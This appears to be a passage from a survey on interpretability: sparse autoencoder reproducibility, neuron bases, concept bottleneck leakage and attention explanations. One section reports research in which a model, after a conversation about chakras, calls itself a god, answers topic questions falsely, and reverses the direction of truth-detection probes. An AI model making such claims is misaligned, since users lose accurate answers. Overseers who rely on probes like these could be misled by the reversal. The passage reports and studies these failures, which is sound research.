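In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B came close to the reference in reconstruction, but only 2% of the atoms matched under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. With 50 million activations, 29% matched. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that two dictionaries contain the same atoms. In one example from another type of SAE, an atom for words about cancer and other medical topics was paired with an atom for mathematical expressions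 and code.

Even these figures may be too high. In two of the three example pairs in the paper, both members have the same index in their respective dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also proved that a dictionary trained on part of the data will converge on the one trained on all of it under four conditions. Both runs must have the same objective, there must be enough data for the measured loss to approach the true loss, training must find the best dictionary, and that dictionary must be unique apart from the order of its atoms. More data helps only with measuring the loss. Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the many local optima in SAE training, so training may not find the best dictionary. The crowded subspaces suggest that there may be no unique best dictionary either, in which case two runs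 could end with different, equally good dictionaries even with unlimited data.

Changing the sparsity rule has a larger effect. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE, each with 16,384 atoms, on the same layer of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK, listed in the table, trains one dictionary to work at several values of k.

| Sparsity rule | Atoms in use per token | Variance explained | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
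|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on weights | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Penalty on weights | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older penalty method almost eliminates unstable atoms, but it uses 91 atoms per token and still explains slightly less than TopK does with 32. An auditor who chooses it gets more reproducible explanations, but they are about three times as long. JumpReLU seems a reasonable compromise here, with about a third as many unstable atoms as TopK and nearly the same reconstruction quality.

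*Weight regularisation* adds a penalty on the numbers in W and D. Jedryszek and Crook tried it with three starting seeds on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, an even smaller research model. The strictly shared portion of atoms still live after training rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty raised the share of reproducible atoms from 2% to 35%, but it also eliminated most of the dictionary. In the setting with 40 atoms in use, only 1,699 of 16,384 atoms remained. The number of reproducible atoms therefore less than doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, though they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size to check. Paulo and Belrose's finding that smaller dictionaries overlap more is consistent with this explanation.

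Another experiment tested *steering*, which means adding an atom to the model's activations while it writes and checking whether the text shifts toward the atom's described concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 sampled atoms, because the automatic method couldn't produce a valid description for them. Counting those as failures would lower the rate to 8.0%.

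*Archetypal dictionaries*, which Fel and colleagues published in 2025, restrict the atoms instead of the weights. Gerasimov and colleagues describe the method as anchoring each atom to typical points taken from the data. The anchors reduce how much the starting weights affect where an atom ends up. They also rule out atoms far from every anchor, even those that would suit some unusual input.

Pooling uses the differences between runs instead of trying to prevent them. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the atoms from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining atom recurs across runs. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most reliable atoms and trained it briefly. Its reconstruction was close to that of an ordinary SAE, and a modest number of source runs was enough for stable atoms to dominate. A dictionary built from the least reliable atoms did much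 worse.

Pooling seems the most useful remedy for an auditor because it also produces a record of how reliable each atom is, but it requires several training runs. During the brief final training, some atoms drifted back toward less reproducible directions. This suggests that those directions help with reconstruction and that a fully stable dictionary would reconstruct less accurately.

### Using the model's own neurons

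Seed dependence comes from training a second network to explain the first. Several papers in 2026 argue that this step may be unnecessary because the model's own *neurons* are good enough atoms. A neuron here is one unit in the middle of a language model's feed-forward layer, the part of each block that processes one token at a time. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running representation of the token. These vectors form a dictionary that the model already contains, and together the neurons reproduce the layer's output exactly.

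Researchers had moved away from neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this picture came mostly from older models and poor tools. In preliminary checks of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job.

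In Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs for tracing a model's computations.

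In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the Gospel of John. Its effect on the output is the same in both cases, which is what a fixed vocabulary needs. But an auditor who saw that neuron in two explanations would be wrong to conclude that the model had considered the same thing twice.

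The neuron basis has other limits, mainly the length of its explanations. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation with 286,000 terms is too long to read, so someone has to group or rank the neurons, which creates a new vocabulary with its own choices. inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-active group of neurons untouched. Their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when that group is counted, rather than 7.8%.

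Results also vary between models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the older image network AlexNet. The neurons accounted for less of the network's behaviour and were harder for people to understand. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements in architecture made the late layers of another old image network far more readable. The two findings are compatible, but the AlexNet result means that an auditor can't assume neurons will work for the model under review.

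Using neurons as the vocabulary avoids training a dictionary, but a model retrained from scratch would still have different neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that fine-tuning, by contrast, reuses the functions a model's neurons already had.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Even a perfectly reproducible atom could change meaning with context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), using a vector that separates true answers from false ones. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

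They wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and fed the model each question with both possible answers. They recorded the model's activation at the word "Yes" or "No", then fitted a linear classifier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The classifier's weights form a fixed direction, and a higher score along it should mean that an answer is factual.

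To follow the direction through a conversation, they computed a *margin*:

margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, incorrect answer)]

Here φ is the classifier's score, and the sum runs over all the questions in a set. If the correct answer to a question scores 4 and the incorrect one −3, that question adds 7 to the sum. A negative margin means incorrect answers now score higher overall, so the direction points the wrong way.

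The researchers first told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The classifier's margin turned negative on questions outside its training data, and a direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed as well. But the classifier may have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give, rather than which was factual. The researchers therefore refitted it with opposite-day examples included, so that the new direction had to identify the true answer whether or not the model was reversing its replies.

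The new direction also reversed. The researchers replayed two existing conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin for basic facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the topic of the conversation became negative. Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern, as the percentages of correct answers show:

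| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

People can dispute the correct answer to a question like "Do you experience qualia?", but the chakras conversation gives the same result with less room for argument.

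The reversal seems to depend on the role the model is playing. In a scripted debate between two copies of a language model, the direction flipped as each side spoke. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had a much weaker effect, and a story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost none. When the researchers extended the chakras conversation with a turn in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin partly recovered.

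An auditor checking a truth detector in the middle of a conversation needs to use questions with known answers on the topic under discussion. In these conversations, the detector would have passed a check on basic facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, while giving reversed readings on the topic itself. An auditor who asked only about basic facts would have missed the reversal.

The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a related direction just before the model answers, and adding it normally pushed the model toward "yes". After the chakras conversation it pushed toward "no", but after the consciousness conversation it worked as expected. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so the problem may grow with model size. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and they fitted their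 directions with a classifier instead of taking them from an SAE. It is still an inference that SAE atoms reverse in the same way, though nothing in SAE training rules it out.

*Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examined how a reversal develops from layer to layer. The researchers computed one factuality direction for prompts that told a model to be honest and another for prompts that told it to lie. In a Llama model, the two directions were roughly parallel in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and were almost opposite by the later ones. The direction for left and right changed in the same way when the model had to describe a scene from another person's viewpoint.

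Reading the model at an earlier layer, before the direction reverses, might work for an explicit instruction to lie. It would not have worked for Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, because the direction had already reversed by the first layer where they could reliably detect factuality, about a third of the way through the model.

### What stays the same when the context changes

If context moves concepts in an orderly way, their relations could be more stable than their positions. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied this in 23 language models. They placed each of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others that brought out, for example, the feelings or situations associated with the word. A word's *displacement* is the difference between its activation in the neutral sentence and its activation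 in one of the others.

The most important direction explained only 7–15% of the variation in the words' displacements, so an auditor couldn't correct for context by subtracting one vector. But words for concrete things moved in more similar directions than abstract words did, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

The pattern also carried over between models. Hu and colleagues measured how similarly the words moved in one model, then used those similarities to predict how held-out words would move in another. For example, if "debt" moves much like "loan" and "mortgage" in model A, the method predicts its movement in model B from how those two words move there. These predictions were significantly better than chance, and they got worse when the researchers distorted the similarities.

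An auditor may be able to rely more on the relations between concepts than on the position of any one concept. However, the evidence comes from short, fixed sentences, and relations can change over a longer conversation. In the chakras conversation, answers about chakras switched sides while answers about basic science stayed where they were, so the relation between the two groups changed.

A fixed vector can change meaning because its meaning depends on which inputs produce it and on what the later layers do with it, and context can change both. If two loan applicants both have a weight of 0.8 on atom 12 in a fixed dictionary, their activations contain the same amount of the same vector, but the vector may stand for high debt in only one case, or push the two decisions in different directions.

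A direction's effect can change with its weight and with the other directions added alongside it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that makes a language model perform four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward one task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one. These vectors do not fit the normal reading of a code, in which weights of 0.8 and 0.3 mean a lot of one concept plus a little of another. Because Hewitt trained them to behave this way, the result shows that directions can do so, but not that the atoms in a typical dictionary do.

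## Leakage and intervention experiments on concept bottleneck models

Learned atoms have no names until someone describes them, and many disappear when researchers retrain the dictionary. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) avoids both problems because people choose its concepts and label training examples with them before training starts. Its list of names stays the same after retraining. But a network still computes the number or vector for each concept, and that can contain more information than the name suggests.

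### From a photograph to a species

Many experiments on CBMs use CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs covering 200 bird species. In its most common form, the photographs come with yes/no labels for 112 concepts, such as "black wings" and "medium-sized". The model identifies a bird in two steps:

1. A network called the *concept encoder* turns the photograph into 112 scores. Each score estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that a concept is present.
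2. The *label predictor*, often a single linear layer, works out the species from those scores alone.

Between the two steps, an expert can make an *intervention*. If the model gives "black wings" a score of 0.2 and the bird clearly has black wings, the expert changes the score to 1 and runs the label predictor again, which may change the predicted species.

Developers can train the two parts separately, fitting the label predictor to the true concept labels. They can also train them jointly, with a single loss:

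loss = species error + λ × concept error

When λ is small, training puts species accuracy ahead of concept accuracy.

For each named concept i, a concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the photograph x, cᵢ⁺(x) for "present" and cᵢ⁻(x) for "absent", and uses them to estimate a probability pᵢ(x). It then mixes them:

ĉᵢ(x) = pᵢ(x) cᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − pᵢ(x)) cᵢ⁻(x)

Suppose one photograph's two "black wings" vectors are (2, 1) and (0, −1), and another's are (1, 3) and (−1, −1). If the probability is 0.75 for both photographs, the mixtures are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). The label predictor receives different vectors, although both explanations read "black wings, 75%".

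The difference remains after an intervention. If an expert confirms that both birds have black wings, the probabilities become 1 and the label predictor receives (2, 1) for one bird and (1, 3) for the other. In an ordinary CBM, the same correction would give the label predictor the number 1 for both birds.

### Measuring leakage

Even a single concept score can carry information beyond whether the concept is present, an effect called *leakage*. For example, a network could give "black wings" a score of 0.91 for every raven and 0.97 for every crow. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart.

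Researchers define leakage using *mutual information*, I(A;B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true yes/no value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the species.

- *Task leakage* means that the representation contains more information about the species than the true concept does: I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y).
- *Inter-concept leakage* means that it contains more information about another concept than the true concept does: I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ).

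Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. A model recommends cancer treatments using concepts from a biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for this, so training may push that information into the grade score. A doctor who corrects the grade could then erase that information without knowing it was there.

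Their task leakage score for a concept is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)] / H(Y))

where H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the answer, so the score runs from 0 to 1. They estimate the information terms from nearest neighbours, in effect by checking whether examples with similar concept scores tend to have the same answer. A similar score covers pairs of concepts. Both scores were close to zero for models with separate training and strict yes/no concepts, which by construction should not leak. An earlier measure gave such models clearly positive values.

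Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different quantity, I(Y;Ĉ|C), the information the model's scores add about the answer once every true concept is known. To estimate it, they compare how well two classifiers predict the answer, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the true concepts plus the model's scores. On synthetic data with known leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as expected. However, they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which the true quantity cannot be.

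The two measures can disagree. If the "black wings" score also encodes beak shape, and beak shape is on the list, Parisini and colleagues' score can count this as leakage. Makonnen and colleagues' measure, I(Y;Ĉ|C), can't, because it takes the true beak shape as known. On the full CUB list, where the 112 concepts already determine the species, it is zero by definition. This measure is suited to checking whether the list is missing anything, and the per-concept leakage scores to checking whether each concept encodes only what its name says.

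Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two CBMs on images of simple 3D shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, the first model's answer accuracy stayed at 100%, while the second's fell to about 33%. The second model's scores had all been on the correct side of 0.5, so the replacement changed no predicted concept and only removed the detail in the scores that its label predictor depended on.

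### What leaked in concept embeddings

In a CEM, the concept error applies only to the probability, so training doesn't limit what else the vectors contain. Parisini and colleagues found that a CEM's task accuracy rose and fell with the amount of information its vectors held about the answer, not with its concept accuracy. They also cite an earlier experiment on CUB in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left a CEM's accuracy essentially unchanged, which suggests that most of its accuracy didn't come from the named concepts.

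Stronger concept supervision, which reduces leakage in ordinary CBMs, didn't eliminate it here. The probabilities contained less leaked information, but the vectors contained more information about other concepts. An auditor who examined only the probabilities would wrongly conclude that the leakage was gone.

This last result is less certain than the others. The definition requires comparing the vectors with the true yes/no concepts, but the researchers couldn't do this because the estimates are biased in ways that depend on a vector's length. They compared CEMs with one another instead. When concepts are correlated, as bird traits are, a vector that represents its own concept better will also predict related concepts better, which could explain some of the rise.

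Parisini and colleagues argue that an ordinary CBM has leakage if an expert's corrections make its answers worse. Leakage is still possible when the corrections help, so an improvement doesn't prove that the model uses the concepts properly.

CEMs can pass this test while leaking. During training, developers often set some probabilities to their true values so that the model learns to respond to corrections. This can reward the network for putting more information about the species into whichever vector matches the true value. If the bird has black wings, the "present" vector might also encode that it is a raven. When an expert sets the probability to 1, the model uses only that vector, and the hidden species information improves accuracy. The researchers call this *alignment leakage*. They found it on CUB and one synthetic dataset, but not on the other three datasets they tested.

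### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that leakage is often necessary. Real concept lists are rarely complete because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need. A model that uses only an incomplete list has to be less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga, who introduced CEMs with colleagues in 2022, proposes calling leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions:

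- *Sufficiency:* the leaked part contains all the information about the answer that is in the input but missing from the concepts.
- *Localisation:* the information about each named concept stays in the part of the representation that an expert's correction changes.

Measuring localisation directly is usually impractical, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty, L_int, which is the model's task error after every concept is set to its true value. The penalty trains the label predictor to respond correctly to corrected concepts while still using the leaked part. Under some assumptions, minimising it is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation should follow, because training tends to find simple solutions and reading a concept from where the correction puts it is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

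The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. It compared a strict CBM, whose parts were trained separately, with a *Hybrid CBM*, which supplements the concept scores with unlabelled numbers (here 500). The Hybrid CBM, trained with L_int, identified 73.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for the strict model. It predicted the concepts almost as well and gained more from corrections.

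Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights in each label predictor for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two strict models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, and a Hybrid CBM without L_int shared only 2.01 with the strict model. In another test, an ordinary network with no concept error in its loss began to respond to corrections once training included L_int. The neurons assigned to the concepts also came to predict them fairly well, scoring 80.8%, where 50% is chance.

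These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are weaker evidence about explanations. Even if the five largest weights belong to named concepts, the other 500 numbers together may still determine many predictions, and a gain of nearly 26 percentage points suggests that they often do. The 500 positions in a Hybrid CBM are the same for every photograph, so they form a fixed but unnamed vocabulary. Similar weights there are therefore little evidence about a CEM, in which the vectors themselves change. L_int did make CEMs respond to corrections, but Parisini and colleagues had already shown that this test is insufficient.

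Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that a strict model with an incomplete list can't fully explain its predictions either, so its users give up accuracy and gain nothing. This seems wrong for models with yes/no concepts. Such a model may name the wrong species, but its 22 concept values and weights fully explain the prediction, because anyone who has them can reproduce the answer exactly, even though the concepts don't fully describe the bird.

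### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int measures error after an expert has corrected every concept. With 50 or 100 concepts to check, most experts will correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026) examined what happens when only some concepts have been corrected. The team included Espinosa Zarlenga and one of Parisini's co-authors, so the paper is partly a joint test by people who had disagreed.

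They proved that the two conditions for benign leakage, localisation and sufficiency, don't guarantee safe corrections. For any tolerance, however small, and any bound, however large, there is a case in which localisation holds exactly, sufficiency falls short by less than the tolerance, and correcting the concepts increases the expected error by more than the bound.

The harm arises because a correction changes a concept score but leaves the leaked information unchanged. For example, an encoder might regularly mistake one species' hooked beak for a straight one. The label predictor could then learn to identify that species from "straight beak" together with a certain pattern in the leaked information. Changing the score to "hooked beak" produces a combination that was rare or absent in training, so a correct prediction may become wrong.

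To find out how often this happens, Verghese and colleagues drew 80 lists of 50 concepts from the 312 in CUB. They trained three Hybrid CBMs on each list and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average error was at any point higher than before the first correction.

With L_int, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error slightly, but 91.2% of the orders were harmful at some point. The researchers then added a second penalty, L_mono:

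L_mono = average of max(0, error after one more correction − error before it)

This penalizes any step that makes things worse. It reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in error from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

Harmful steps were very common but usually small. Even without L_mono, the average worst increase was about a quarter of the 0.0198 increase that full correction caused in models with neither penalty. However, a small average over many birds can include a few serious errors. Harm was also greater when the concept list left out more of what mattered, which is the situation that benign leakage is supposed to handle. The experiments covered only Hybrid CBMs, so how often partial corrections harm CEMs remains an open question.

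### Corrections on noisy images

Experts are most useful when an input is unusual, such as a grainy X-ray that a radiologist can still read. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested experts' corrections on such inputs by adding random black and white specks to images. With every concept corrected, an ordinary CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but a CEM remained much less accurate on the noisy images.

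This happens because a correction selects a vector, such as (2, 1) or (1, 3) in the earlier example, but doesn't recompute it, so any distortion from noise remains. The researchers call this *leakage poisoning*.

Their remedy, MixCEM, builds each vector from a fixed part and a part that depends on the input:

cᵢ⁺(x) = c̄ᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(pᵢ)) rᵢ⁺(x)

The vector c̄ᵢ⁺ is the same for every photograph, and rᵢ⁺(x) is the leaked part. H(pᵢ) measures the model's uncertainty about the concept. At a probability of 0.5, H is 1 and the leaked part disappears. At 0.99, H is about 0.08 and 92% of the leaked part remains. Noise tends to make the model less certain, so the leaked part shrinks when it is least reliable. However, if the model is confidently wrong about a strange input, most of the leaked part remains.

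After corrections on noisy images, MixCEM was more accurate than the other leaky models, by up to about 48% over the CEM. On most datasets it also did at least about as well as a classifier that saw only the corrected concepts, which seems a reasonable minimum for a model that receives an expert's help. Without corrections, it was still fragile. With an incomplete concept list for CUB, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced accuracy from about 74% to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM.

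### Accuracy, correction and audit

Whether leakage is desirable depends on the model's purpose. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared accuracy on clean images between full and shortened concept lists. The shortened lists kept 25% of the concepts for birds and 10% for AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal.

| Model | Birds, full list | Birds, short list | Animals, full list | Animals, short list |
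|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| CBM | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| CEM | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| MixCEM | 76.5% | 74.5% | 89.9% | 88.7% |

There is clear evidence that leakage improves accuracy when the concept list is short. With a full list, the CBM was almost as accurate as an ordinary network, so leakage helped but was not necessary.

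For correction by experts, leaky models trained to respond to corrections did best on clean images with incomplete concept lists. On noisy images, a fixed value or a mostly fixed vector was safer. High accuracy and a good result after full correction are not enough to show that a model will work well when experts correct only a few concepts. Developers would have to test the corrections that experts are likely to make, in a realistic order.

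The evidence favours strict bottlenecks for auditing. An auditor comparing two birds labelled "black wings, 75%" needs to know that the same information entered both decisions. A strict CBM guarantees that the label predictor receives the same value for both birds, although the encoder may have derived that value from the wrong features. A CEM doesn't guarantee that the label predictor receives the same input. MixCEM comes closer because an auditor can inspect the fixed part once and then measure how far each case departs from it.

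Parisini and colleagues suggest that, before choosing, developers train several label predictors, from simple to complex, on the true concept labels. If none of them is accurate enough, the concept list is probably incomplete, and a joint model will tend to leak. In that case they recommend adding concepts or, if none are available, concluding that the data don't suit a concept-based model.

### Making a fixed list longer

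*Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Liu, Zhang and Gu, adds a "dynamic" bank of learned concepts to a "static" one. Its model, HybridCBM, is different from the similarly named Hybrid CBM with unlabelled numbers. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, writes the static concepts as short descriptions of each class. CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same vector space, then turns these descriptions into vectors. The dynamic concepts start as random vectors and change during training. A small language model then translates each trained vector into words.

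"Dynamic" here describes training only. Once training ends, the vectors are the same for every image, so HybridCBM has a fixed vocabulary.

The learned concepts raised accuracy. With 20 concepts per class, a fully static bank averaged 84.9% over ten datasets and a fully dynamic one 87.2%, about the same as a classifier with no concepts. But high accuracy did not mean the concepts were readable. When Liu and colleagues trained the dynamic bank for accuracy alone, the model scored 84.60%, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, classified only about 0.05% of the translated concepts as relevant to the image. Adding losses that pulled the vectors towards meaningful text raised relevance to 46.2% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 84.54%.

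The static concepts were only slightly more relevant, at 47–49%. A vector can be stable even if its label is useless as a reason for the model's decision. For example, one concept listed for a photograph of a Laysan albatross was that the bird lays four to six white eggs, which a photograph doesn't normally show.

Another option is to leave part of the vocabulary unnamed but report how much it contributes. Guide Labs, an interpretability company, did this in August 2026 with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they first built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and labelled the training text with them. Just before the model chooses its words, it splits its activation into three parts:

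h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of named concept vectors, u is a weighted sum of vectors for unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself, and ε is the residual. The last step of the model is linear, so the score for each possible next word splits into the same three parts. The named vectors don't change with the input, so a given weight on a concept adds the same amount to a given word's score in every context. This makes contributions comparable across cases.

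A residual makes any such split exact, so the size of each part matters. In Steerling-8B, named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, somewhat below the 91.5% predicted from the trend in smaller models. The combined share doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could read, so an auditor would want the named share separately. For example, if the named concepts add 2 to a word's score, the unnamed ones add 3 and the residual adds 0.5, the combined share is 91%, but the named share is only 36%.

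The automatic concept names scored fairly well. People who saw the words most associated with a concept gave the automatic names an average rating of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. In a separate check of the trained model, a language model compared each concept's name with the words the concept's vector promotes and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5.

The loss in capability was moderate, with Steerling-8B coming within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Leakage is still possible. Madsen and colleagues note that training a model to predict text can push extra information into the weights on named concepts. To limit this, they substituted the true concept labels during training, always at first and less often later. This should reduce leakage, but an exact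 split can't detect it, because the split credits the whole contribution to the named concept even if the weight also encodes something else.

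## Tests of whether attention explains a decision

Attention calculates, for each input, how much of each item in a collection a network uses. These weights are easy to display as a heat map, and people often read a heat map over the words of a loan application as showing which words led to a refusal. Whether that reading is right depends on what the items are and on what happens to the decision when someone changes the weights or removes the items.

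### How attention works

The network computes a *query* vector q for the current step. Each item i has a *key* vector kᵢ, which the network compares with the query, and a *value* vᵢ, which is what the item contributes. If the keys have d numbers each, then

αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

The weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose the query is (2, 0, 2, 0) and the items are three words from a loan application: "salaried" with key (1, 0, 1, 0), "bankrupt" with key (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Tuesday" with key (0, 1, 0, 1). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the formula turns these into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With the query (0, 2, 0, 2), the weights are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.

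Each word's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its value. Suppose the values are single numbers that raise or lower the applicant's score: 0.1 for "salaried", −2 for "bankrupt" and 1 for "Tuesday". Under the original query, the contributions are 0.07, −0.49 and 0.09. A heat map of the weights would highlight "salaried", even though "bankrupt" has by far the largest effect.

Each layer of a language model runs many of these calculations in parallel, and each one is called a *head*. The items are usually input tokens. Their keys and values change with the surrounding text, so "bankrupt" has different vectors in two applications. But a network can also attend to a fixed store of concepts, rules or training examples.

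### Mixing explanations from a fixed dictionary

A *contextual explanation network*, which Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) introduced in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, has a fixed store of complete explanations. Each atom θₖ is a list of weights for features that people can read, such as survey answers. A deep network looks at the rest of the input, x, and computes attention weights over the K atoms. The mixture then scores the readable features z:

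θ(x) = α₁(x)θ₁ + … + α_K(x)θ_K

f(x, z) = θ(x)ᵀz

For example, one atom might give weights of 0.8 to an unreliable water source and 0.1 to mud-brick walls, and another might give 0.2 and 0.9. Attention weights of 0.9 on the first atom and 0.1 on the second produce an explanation with concept weights of 0.74 and 0.18. This network can only mix the atoms in its dictionary, whereas a self-explaining network can use any concept weights for each input.

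An auditor can read the dictionary before anyone uses the model. In a 16-atom network for film reviews, Al-Shedivat and colleagues found two atoms that gave opposite weights to a topic about children and Disney and a topic about sex and violence. This makes sense because violence counts against a family film.

*The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2018) applied the method to poverty in Uganda. The data covered 642 clusters of households, with satellite images as x and 65 survey features as z. The dictionary had 32 atoms, but the trained network nearly always used one of two explanations, tending to use M1 for urban areas and M2 for rural ones. The two gave quite different weights to features such as the reliability of the water source and the share of houses with unburnt brick walls. The 2017 paper reports the same two explanations from a dictionary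 of 16 atoms.

This makes cases easy to compare. If two districts both get M1, an auditor can multiply the differences in their survey answers by M1's weights to see what separates their scores. If one gets M1 and the other M2, the auditor can compare M1's weights with M2's to see which features count differently. The attention weights and the dictionary are enough to rebuild any explanation, so nobody has to save new atoms for each case.

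The choice between M1 and M2 could still reveal the answer, as with the feature selectors described earlier. If the images predict poverty well, the network can learn one explanation for "poor" and another for "not poor" and ignore the survey. To prevent this, Al-Shedivat and colleagues proposed a training term that rewards explanations that don't reveal the answer. They also measured how uncertain the answer was for someone who knew only which explanation the network had chosen. The uncertainty was 77% for M1 and 72% for M2, which they considered high enough to trust the explanations.

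These figures are less reassuring than they look. If 100% is the uncertainty of a fair coin, they correspond to splits of about 77–23 and 80–20 between the two answers. Someone who always guessed the more common answer for the chosen explanation would be right nearly 80% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the complete model. The researchers also proved a lower bound on how much the readable features contribute to accuracy, but for a yes/no question this bound is never above zero.

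### Fitting an explanation to noise

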